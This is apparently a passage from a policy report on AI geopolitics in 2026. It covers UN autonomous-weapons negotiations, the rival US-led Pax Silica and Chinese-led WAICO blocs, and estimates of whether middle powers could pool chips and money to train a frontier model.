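Money matters much more for the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres proposed in February 2026 to help developing countries use AI (Guterres, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, 2026). He had earlier given the Assembly a report on voluntary ways to finance such help, as IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) noted. On 1 July he still said only that he would "soon" set out proposals for building countries' capacity, and he mentioned no sum or donors. A majority of the Assembly could create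 the fund quickly, but most of the governments voting for it would hope to receive money from it.

### How one state can hold up a weapons text

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. Its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely is not an autonomous weapon.

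Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of new rules want another on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so each in effect has a veto. A state can block the final text or, much earlier, the agenda or the negotiators' instructions.

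In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the kind of instrument, according to a United Nations document (2025). States that opposed a treaty could accept this because the experts would describe what an agreement might contain without deciding whether to have one. The group's chair presented its final report as adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

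At the start of the experts' March session, just over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that more than 70 had said so by the end of the week, with a group of African states among the newcomers. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among the states that were ready.

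That is 66 of 128, or just over half. If the parties decided by simple majority and all voted, 65 votes would be enough to open negotiations. Under consensus, any one of the other 62 could block negotiations by objecting.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Russia's procedural objections also forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. The parties agreed on a compromise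 after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

Under the compromise, the experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Guterres had wanted a finished, binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but regretted that procedural disputes had kept the parties from reviewing how well they were applying the existing convention.

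The new instructions go a little further than those of 2023, since the experts may now develop an instrument and not just its elements. Russia or the United States could have blocked even this. One possible reason they didn't is that objecting to everything in Geneva might have led other states to write a treaty elsewhere, where neither country would have a veto. The Greek news site InfoCom reported that some observers and former military officials were already saying states should be prepared to consider a new process outside the convention.

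### The same weapons in the General Assembly

The contrast between the panel and the weapons talks can't fairly be attributed to the voting rule alone, because a great power concedes much less by accepting a report on AI research than by accepting a ban on weapons its army may want. The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons are a better comparison with the talks, because the subject is the same and only the voting rule and the legal force differ.

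In 2025, 156 states supported an Assembly resolution that urged the convention's parties to finish their work on the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution, and the International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states, more than belong to the convention, behind its call to negotiate an instrument. A month later, the parties in Geneva declined to begin those negotiations.

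Majority voting therefore allowed a stronger text to pass, but the text was only a request, and the states that could refuse it did so at the next meeting. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so governments that vote against one and lose heavily can continue as before.

Supporters could write their own treaty instead. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the convention had produced only weak restrictions. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine treaty. Such a treaty can still do some good, because its members get rid of their own weapons and outsiders may be embarrassed to use theirs.

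It would be harder to repeat this with autonomous weapons, because members would be giving up a technology that their enemies were still improving. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol under the convention. A protocol that Russia also accepted would limit both armies, at least on paper, whereas a separate treaty without Russia would limit only Ukraine's. Countries in that position have good reason to stay with the consensus talks, even though Russia can hold up the talks again when the experts make their recommendation in 2028.

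## Can a country belong to both the American and the Chinese AI bloc?

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, so countries can take part in the Assembly's work on AI without choosing a side. Outside the UN, the United States and China have each founded an AI grouping. The American one, Pax Silica, dates from December 2025, and the founding agreement of the Chinese one, WAICO, dates from July 2026. Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica and signed up to WAICO. American officials have drafted a letter telling governments that they can't belong to both, but neither grouping has yet given its members much that they would miss if they left.

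### Pax Silica and the 35 signatures

Pax Silica covers the supply chains for AI models, chips and the minerals that go into them. A government joins by signing a declaration that is not legally binding. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. The European Commission signed for the whole EU, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az.

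In June 2026, at Pax Silica's second summit, 35 governments signed a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement. It covers cooperation on AI research, computing infrastructure, energy and critical minerals, according to Outlook India. The signatories declared a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, which requires little of a government. Some already belonged to Pax Silica, while others only wanted closer ties with Washington on AI.

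### What the San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Tulsa Today, which reprinted the State Department's release, gives its full wording.

The ten agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". They define sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that manage them. Both definitions are broad. For example, a chipmaking machine is a sensitive technology, and on a natural reading, an engineer's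 knowledge of how to repair it is too.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, on innovation policy, AI use in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of AI itself. But the declaration contains no budget, deadline or penalty, and it does not require signatories to block exports, share chips or stay out of other organisations.

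Israel's government presented the declaration more ambitiously. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, the declaration was meant to advance "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technology together and depend less on outside suppliers. The declaration itself does not use that phrase. The ten countries also did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The US government has used the term "super intelligence" since President Trump ordered the change, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. A footnote to the declaration says that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

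Kazakhstan, the Philippines and the EU were not among the ten. The signing took place at a retreat for Pax Silica's founders, so the three may have been absent only because they joined later. Still, a smaller group could let Washington discuss sensitive matters without expelling anyone from the larger one.

On 25 November, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still counted ten signatories. Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* accused them of building an "exclusive small circle" and argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose their companies a market. The declaration doesn't name China, but the signatories almost certainly had it in mind when they referred to economic coercion and "non-market policies".

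### WAICO's members and its missing rules

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, but for almost a year no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai at a ceremony attended by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. They included ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Russian news site 360.ru listed all 29, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Oman and Kazakhstan.

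Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the total to 37 countries, none of which belongs to the G7 or the EU. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

One of them, Kenya, also helped found the international network of AI testing institutes, whose American member wants it to "counter authoritarian influence". Washington is not known to have complained about Kenya, perhaps because the network deals with testing methods rather than chips or minerals.

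China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation on AI and its "healthy, orderly development". It will have its headquarters in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology and services among WAICO's aims. The Russian business site Klerk adds that WAICO will help members align their national strategies, run joint research and training, and use AI in industry and medicine. Zakon.kz reported that a Kazakh government draft limited WAICO's work to civilian purposes.

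The Chinese ministry's summary leaves out how members will vote, who will pay and how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The voting rules could give China a formal veto, like the one its share of the votes gives it over major decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Even if every member had one vote, China would have plenty of informal influence, because it would host the staff and would probably be the largest donor.

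A country usually becomes a full member of an organisation like this only after it signs the agreement and its government or parliament ratifies or accepts it. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, in a decision released by Xinhua, the state news agency. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and described WAICO as still being set up, the business newspaper Yicai reported. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

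Russia came next, as far as is publicly known. Vesti reported on 18 November that the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a resolution accepting the agreement. The foreign ministry was to notify China. Klerk reports that both the Russian resolution and the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it may have confused the two. If it is right about the agreement, either the ratification threshold was very low or several other countries had ratified without much publicity.

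### From "purity test" to draft ultimatum

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, at first suggested that members could also work with China. In January 2026 he said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that he was not interested in a "purity test". "If you held everyone to that standard, you would quickly run out of friends," he added (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*).

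On 14 August, Reuters reported on a State Department draft addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials wrote that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They urged governments to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China, but according to Outlook Business, a US official explained the message to Reuters as "you can't have it both ways".

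The draft is less of a reversal than it looks. In January Helberg was talking about doing business with China, which nearly every member does, and WAICO did not yet have a founding agreement. Under the draft, a government could trade with China, buy Chinese equipment and use Chinese AI models, as long as it stayed out of WAICO. The official who spoke to Reuters went a little further, saying that a country could hardly present itself as a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

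There is no public evidence that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not learn when it would be sent. The State Department refused to discuss what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Three weeks later, Wong and colleagues were still writing about "whether or not" it would be sent. A leaked draft can deliver much of the warning anyway, and it lets Washington avoid backing down publicly if anyone ignores it.

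China's embassy replied that politicising technology and trade would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". China has not publicly demanded that WAICO's members leave Pax Silica. It accepted Kazakhstan as a founder three weeks after Kazakhstan joined the American group, and it reportedly invited the EU as well. This openness also suits China because it cannot yet replace American chips. If every country had to choose, those building large data centres would have a strong reason to choose the United States.

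The leak may have discouraged other governments from signing with China, but the signing dates aren't enough to tell. At least 37 countries had signed by the end of July, two weeks before the Reuters report, and China counted 38 founding members in November, so at most one founder signed after July. A successful threat could explain this, but so could China closing the list of founding members, or most interested governments signing at the first opportunity.

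### Kazakhstan's two signatures

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, the first Central Asian country to do so. Its government hoped for investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech factories. The State Department publicised the accession and pointed to the country's large reserves of critical minerals.

By then Kazakhstan was already preparing to join WAICO. The ministry responsible for AI put its proposal out for public comment until 15 July, according to the state news agency Kazinform, and a deputy prime minister signed the agreement in Shanghai the next day. The ministry said it wanted to exchange good practice and narrow the technology gap with other countries. These aims overlap with what the government wanted from Washington, and neither set requires a country to pick one partner.

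Reuters described Kazakhstan as the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Pax Silica is a non-binding framework, and Kazakhstan had signed but not ratified the WAICO agreement. China says it was the first to ratify, so Kazakhstan can't have done so before November. The Kazakh government can easily delay by assuring Washington that it is not yet a full member of WAICO and Beijing that ratification is coming. No report suggests that Kazakhstan has withdrawn from either grouping, or that the United States has suspended it from Pax Silica.

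Whether an exclusivity condition works depends on how much a government values each membership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values Pax Silica at 2 and WAICO at 3. If it has to choose, it will keep WAICO. It would do even better to stay in both and wait for Pax Silica to expel it, because at worst it ends up with the 3 it would have chosen anyway. The American threat would then achieve nothing, and might lose the United States a supplier of minerals.

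Now suppose that Pax Silica is worth 6 to a government and WAICO is worth 3. If the government leaves WAICO, it keeps 6. If it stays in both, and *p* is the chance that Washington expels it from Pax Silica, it can expect 3 + 6(1 − *p*) = 9 − 6*p*. It will leave WAICO only if *p* is above 0.5. For the threat to succeed, Washington has to offer something valuable and convince members that it would take it away.

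The United States would find it hard to convince the most useful members that they cannot belong to both blocs. Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants, at a time when China has used its own control of critical minerals against it in their trade war. Expelling the EU would be even harder. According to Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, and the Commission told experts from the member states about the offer. Zerkalo.az does not report an answer. If the EU accepted, Washington would have to decide whether to exclude the home of ASML, whose machines are used to make the most advanced chips. An exception for the EU would then make it awkward to punish Kazakhstan.

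The United States has tried before to keep partners out of a Chinese-led organisation, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. That campaign collapsed after Britain applied to join, but the United States had offered allies little in return for giving up contracts and influence. In AI, it controls chips and models that most countries cannot get elsewhere, so it could offer or withhold much more.

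### Hedging in Southeast Asia

Singapore and the Philippines, two of ASEAN's 11 members, had joined Pax Silica by September 2026. Seven others had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. No member is known to have done both.

Wong and colleagues think ASEAN's members should work with both sides rather than choose one. They warn that Washington could repeat its June order against Anthropic's models. They also argue that Chinese models are cheaper and that Chinese companies lead in using AI in factories and logistics.

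Malaysia and Indonesia have stayed out of Pax Silica, but both signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, so the description of them as having "stayed out of the fray" is only partly true. They hedge by signing up to the Chinese organisation while continuing to buy American chips.

Malaysia can try to belong to both blocs because companies in each need it. It handles 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, and electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3% of its exports. A former trade minister said Malaysian neutrality included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. But the country needs 50,000 engineers and produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year, so it may struggle to make much use of the chips it gets.

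Indonesia offers land and electricity. A 360-megawatt data centre on the island of Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia chips from early 2027, about seven times as many as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has. As in Abu Dhabi, a foreign operator will run the chips, in this case Australia's Firmus Technologies. A Singapore-based developer is helping to build the centre. Still, the project shows that Indonesia's signature in Shanghai did not immediately deter companies from two Pax Silica countries.

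Export licences could still interfere. Indonesia is on the American licence list of November, so any chips that had not yet reached Batam would presumably need one. The list doesn't follow the membership of the two groupings:

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO agreement | On the November licence list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Member | Not signed | Yes |
| Philippines | Member | Not signed | No |
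| Malaysia | Not a member | Signed | Yes |
| Indonesia | Not a member | Signed | Yes |
| Thailand | Not a member | Not known to have signed | Yes |

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same month that its companies began to need licences. Membership of Pax Silica did not exempt it from the requirement, which also covered Thailand even though Thailand had avoided WAICO. Officials wanted to cut off China, so they presumably chose countries that many chips pass through. A Southeast Asian government that joined Pax Silica mainly for easier access to chips would have reason to be disappointed so far.

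Joining can also be unpopular. A news photograph published with Wong and colleagues' article shows people marching against Pax Silica in Manila on 13 August. One march is weak evidence of a serious obstacle, and the Philippines was still a member in September. Opposition might matter more if the government had to ask its legislature for money or give up land for an industrial site, neither of which a non-binding declaration requires.

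### What the Gulf states got

The Gulf states show how much a government can get by dealing with Washington directly. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar belong to Pax Silica, and both signed the San Francisco Declaration. But the large American chip deals in the region followed President Trump's tour of May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica existed. In July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip controls on the Emirates after their support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline on the page carrying MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If the headline is accurate, the Emirates' wartime support mattered more than signing a supply-chain declaration.

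Few other states could copy the Emirates. Malaysia has no comparable military favour to offer, and the Emirates can also fund very large data centres themselves. Oman, their neighbour, signed the WAICO agreement in July and is not known to have lost any American chips or investment as a result, though it had fewer large AI projects to lose.

### Has either side delivered anything?

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. It still had to work with Congress to allocate the money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article from a small outlet that covers US agencies, could not establish from public records how much had been approved or spent.

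The State Department's $250 million fund is not meant to buy AI computing power, and even if the department spent it all, it would cover only a small part of the cost of a leading AI computing cluster. The fund might help a mine or a packaging plant open, but members that hoped for a shared cluster will have to seek one elsewhere.

The most specific project is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would combine shipping records and customs declarations, use AI to pick out suspicious shipments, and speed up trusted ones. The State Department offered up to $50 million, opening applications on 12 August and closing them eight days later. The public listing gave the total funding as $0, though Bureaucracy Times points out that this does not prove the money was missing. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract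 or that work had begun.

If the system is built, trusted shippers would clear customs faster, which would give members a practical reason to stay in Pax Silica. Its operator would also get a detailed view of the trade in chips and minerals, much like the "panopticon effect" that Farrell and Newman describe in banking. Applicants could propose their own technical standards, and it is not yet clear who would have access to the data.

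WAICO, which was still being set up in November, has delivered even less. China's strongest attraction is its open-weight models, but anyone can download and run them, including companies in Pax Silica countries, so a country doesn't have to join WAICO to use them. China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to some of its most advanced models. If it did so but exempted WAICO's members, membership would be worth much more.

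Neither grouping yet meets this report's test of survival, though both are too new to be called dormant. Pax Silica, as a supply-chain club, would have to change where someone buys or builds, and no one has yet traced a mine, factory or data centre to it. WAICO would have to train officials or run joint projects.

For now a country can belong to both blocs because neither demands much and Washington has not enforced its rule. The United States could change this faster than China could, for instance by exempting Pax Silica members from chip licences on condition that they stay out of WAICO. It would then have to trust those members to stop chips from leaking to China. It included Singapore in the November licence rules, which suggests that it does not yet trust even a founding member to do this.

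## Could other countries pool enough compute to train a frontier model if Washington objected?

A group of middle powers could probably pay for a joint frontier model, but they would have to train it on American chips. Washington could stop the project by refusing export licences before the chips arrived. If it objected later, the group could finish a model on the chips it had but would then fall behind. The programmes that countries already share are far too small to train a frontier model, and the largest planned one has no buildings yet.

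### What countries share now

The most developed programme is EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating governments jointly buy supercomputers. Its machines include Jupiter in Germany, and there are 19 AI Factories across Europe. A country outside the EU can join if it takes part in certain EU research or digital programmes, as Britain did in 2024.

Since 20 January 2026 EuroHPC has also been able to support AI gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’* reported that EU governments added safeguards on foreign participation when they approved the change. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes a "majority ownership" rule for the consortia and a ban on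 "high-risk vendors" in their supply chains. The EU has mostly used the term "high-risk vendors" for Chinese companies such as Huawei, so the ban probably rules out Chinese chips as an alternative to American ones.

Outsiders can apparently still be minority partners. The British company Nscale has joined Telia, Nokia and two smaller firms in a bid to build linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

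The Commission opened the tender for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026 and cited a total of €30 billion. It hopes to attract €20 billion of this from private investors, and the EU and national governments would pay at most €10 billion. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU could give four medium-sized projects up to €100 million each and three large ones up to €200 million each in the first phase, for a maximum of €1 billion. The second phase would add at most €4 billion, and participating governments would match the EU's money in both phases.

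Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the sum actually committed at about €1 billion, the same as the EU's share of the first phase. Most of the public money is due to come from the EU's next budget, which starts in 2028, according to ServerNews' *EuroHPC запускает тендер на строительство до семи ИИ-гигафабрик в Евросоюзе* (2026). Every member state must approve that budget.

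Companies had until 12 November to bid for the EU's AI gigafactories. In October, after receiving no offers, Brussels extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers is weak evidence of low interest, because three weeks remained and companies often bid at the last minute. Several consortia are preparing bids, although Deutsche Telekom has doubts about the economics. TelecomTV also gives 3 December as the new deadline for the large sites, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December. For the medium-sized sites, TelecomTV gives 4 February 2027. Nobody has won a contract, and the first site is unlikely to open before mid-2028.

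Smaller projects have produced models such as Apertus, which Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10^24 operations. Switzerland trained Apertus alone, but partners in several countries provide the machines on which the non-profit Public AI lets people use it.

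The Trillion Parameter Consortium also connects working laboratories. It includes American institutions, and *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion essay to the Oxford-led blueprint, presents their membership as proof that AI cooperation need not antagonise a dominant power. But a group with American members would be a poor place to build a model that Washington opposed. Canada and Germany's declaration of February 2026 also covers computing power, but neither government has yet announced a shared machine as a result.

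### Plans for something larger

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, the source of the cost forecasts at the start of this report, leaves membership open to any willing "bridge powers". They recommend a few core sites, fewer than there are members, so that enough researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access in proportion, much as countries do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments would oversee the project, but its appointed leaders could make most decisions without them.

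They also argue that the necessary researchers exist, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning scientists come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous, because a French researcher who has worked in San Francisco for ten years would qualify, and the project would have to persuade her to leave.

Part of the blueprint builds on *An Airbus for AI*, a 2025 proposal by the Public AI Network. Airbus is a popular comparison because several European countries built it together and it now competes with Boeing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) attributes Airbus's success to its own balance sheet, its responsibility for delivery, and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European attempt to link cloud services, had a standards association but little capital, and no single party had to deliver a product. It never produced a rival to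 the American cloud companies.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates the cost of a serious attempt to reach the frontier. He doubts that governments will make one. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders. He would like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join but thinks they depend too much on Washington to be reliable. The project would work like a private AI company, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to handle relations with it. Governments would bear most of the early risk and own the company in return.

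Leicht estimates a total cost of about $500 billion over four years, though he admits that his figures are informed guesses. Chips and data centres take $275–300 billion. Another $80 billion goes to what he calls "a package of bribes", such as cheaper electricity for voters and industries that might otherwise turn against the project. Staff cost $65 billion, because the best researchers would want cash to replace their shares in American companies. The rest includes $25 billion to buy firms such as Mistral and Cohere, $25 billion to use public supercomputers and rent other machines until the new ones are ready, $13 billion for energy and $3 billion for American AI agents. The EU, Canada and Australia would have to spend roughly half a percent of their combined output each year for four years.

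The blueprint's forecast of nearly $21 billion for a leading cluster in 2028 is less than a tenth of Leicht's figure for computing costs, mainly because it covers one cluster at one time. Leicht counts about three million chips bought over four years, enough for failed experiments, several generations of models and the AI agents that would do much of the programming. His figure is the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, while the blueprint's is closer to the cost of reaching it once.

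Brookings instead proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, and create demand by buying together. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Committing 1% of that to jointly developed AI would create €20 billion of orders a year, twice the public money on offer for all the gigafactories. Governments have already budgeted for most of these purchases, so they would not need to agree on new common debt, but they would still have to deal with trade rules that limit discrimination against foreign suppliers.

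| Plan | Members | Cost | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Willing bridge powers | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Member states oversee largely independent managers |
| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia first | About $500 billion over four years | A company with government owners and a czar from each country |
| Brookings | Europe, Japan and South Korea first | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Access according to contribution, and a supermajority for major spending |

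Leicht expects the United States to try to get individual members to leave. It might offer Britain, for example, large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He would therefore have members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they could not take back if they left. Brookings relies more on continuing benefits. A country that left would lose cheap computing and access to the other members' public contracts.

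### How much training could they do?

Suppose the members put 100,000 chips in one place, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they do 40% of the work they could in theory. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

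Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. The shared cluster could match that in about 145 days and the Apertus run in two days.

The difficulty is that the frontier moves. The compute in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year. No comparable estimate seems to be public for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the later rows here simply extend the trend from Grok 4:

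| Year | Operations in a leading run | H100-class chips needed to do it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 720,000 |
| 2027 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.6 million |
| 2028 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 18 million |

The last figure is more than the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide, so the trend may well slow. Newer chips are also faster, so fewer are needed.

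Europe's gigafactories would not keep up with this trend. Each medium-sized site must eventually have three times as many advanced chips as Europe's strongest AI factory, and each large site at least four times as many, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. If that factory is Jupiter, with its 24,000 GPUs, a medium-sized site would need 72,000 chips, a large one at least 96,000, and all seven sites together at least 576,000. If each chip were two and a half times as fast as an H100, roughly like Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 576,000 of them could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. That is ten times the estimate for Grok 4 but only 8% of the trend for 2028, and the sites will probably not reach their full size by then.

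The gigafactories would also have to stop nearly all their other work. EuroHPC and 18 member states plan to buy computing time on them for companies, universities and public bodies. A start-up that was promised 500 chips, for example, could lose them for three months.

Leicht's three million chips would do better. At the same speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, twice what the trend predicts for 2027. But the chips would arrive over four years, and by then the frontier might be well beyond that level.

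Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up some of the difference with better algorithms. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less than the American leaders and came fairly close to them. Leicht replies that the low prices quoted for Chinese models cover only the final run, not the experiments before it. He also thinks that if a radically cheaper method exists, a laboratory with more chips is likely to find it first. He seems right about the odds, though a government might still fund the search because it would cost far less than buying three million chips.

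### What happens when a run crosses borders

Each member will want chips in its own country, and perhaps no single country has enough spare electricity for all of them. But a training run works best in one place, because its chips process different batches of data and then combine their results, typically after every batch. Combining them takes very little time inside a data centre, but it can take longer than the calculation itself when the chips are in different countries.

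For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one complete set of updates is 2,000 gigabytes. A very good link between two countries might carry 50 gigabytes a second, so an exchange takes 40 seconds. If each batch takes 10 seconds to process, the chips are idle for 40 of every 50 seconds.

The sites could instead exchange updates after every 100 batches. They would then work for 1,000 seconds and wait for 40, losing about 4% of their time. But each site's copy of the model changes separately between exchanges, and some of the learning is lost when the sites combine the copies. If 15% of the learning were lost this way (an invented figure, since the real loss depends on the model and the method), a run that would take 100 days without either loss would take about 122.

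The technique works on a small scale. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. France's supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on a related method in which each centre keeps its own data. A trillion-parameter model is a hundred times as large as Prime Intellect's, and nobody is known to have trained a frontier model this way across several countries.

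Splitting the run would also change the members' bargaining positions. Each site would hold a full copy of the model, so no host could keep it from the others. If one of four equal sites withdrew, the other three could finish the remaining training in about a third more time. But the departing country could keep its copy, which might include all the training the others had helped pay for until then.

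### American control of the chips

In a note to the blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that access to computing power means, in practice, access to "U.S.-produced GPUs". Taiwan makes most of these chips, but to American designs and under American export rules. Ariane's backers could develop their rocket from earlier French ones, but the EU has no comparable AI chip to build on.

American licensing rules have changed several times in two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close allies import chips freely and limited most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027 unless they obtained special terms. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In 2025 Washington also required licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China,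 then reversed that decision. In December Trump agreed to let China buy the stronger H200. In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules again and added the licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore and Brazil.

The EU, Canada and Australia are not on the November list, so a consortium of the three could buy chips today. But its data centres would take years to build and fill with chips, and the rules could change several times during those years.

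The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, following a trade deal with the United States. The letters should help if chips are scarce, but the three companies cannot guarantee that the US government will allow the exports. Washington has little reason to object to the gigafactories, which would mostly rent computing time to European businesses and would buy billions of dollars of American products. Leicht thinks it would have more reason to object to a project that openly set out to match American models.

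He sees Nvidia as the project's best ally in Washington, because the company wants many customers and has influence with the Trump administration. Nvidia might care less if it could sell every chip it made to American buyers. Officials might also change their minds once the project began to succeed.

Brookings says Washington could also attach conditions to chip licences, put tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage members from taking part. American officials could read the draft State Department letter's warning against "duplicative initiatives" as covering a project by European and Asian allies.

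Brookings suggests that members prepare for an embargo by buying chips together and keeping a reserve. The reserve would protect hospitals and factories better than it would protect a frontier project. Suppose the members had enough chips in 2027 to match that year's leading training run in 100 days, but could buy no more. If the compute used in leading runs grew fivefold each year, the members would need 500 days to match the leading run of 2028 and almost seven years to match that of 2029. A stockpile might therefore be enough for one frontier model but not a second.

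### The June 2026 order and rented computing

For years, American export controls covered chips and the tools to make them, but not foreigners' use of AI models, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* pointed out. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

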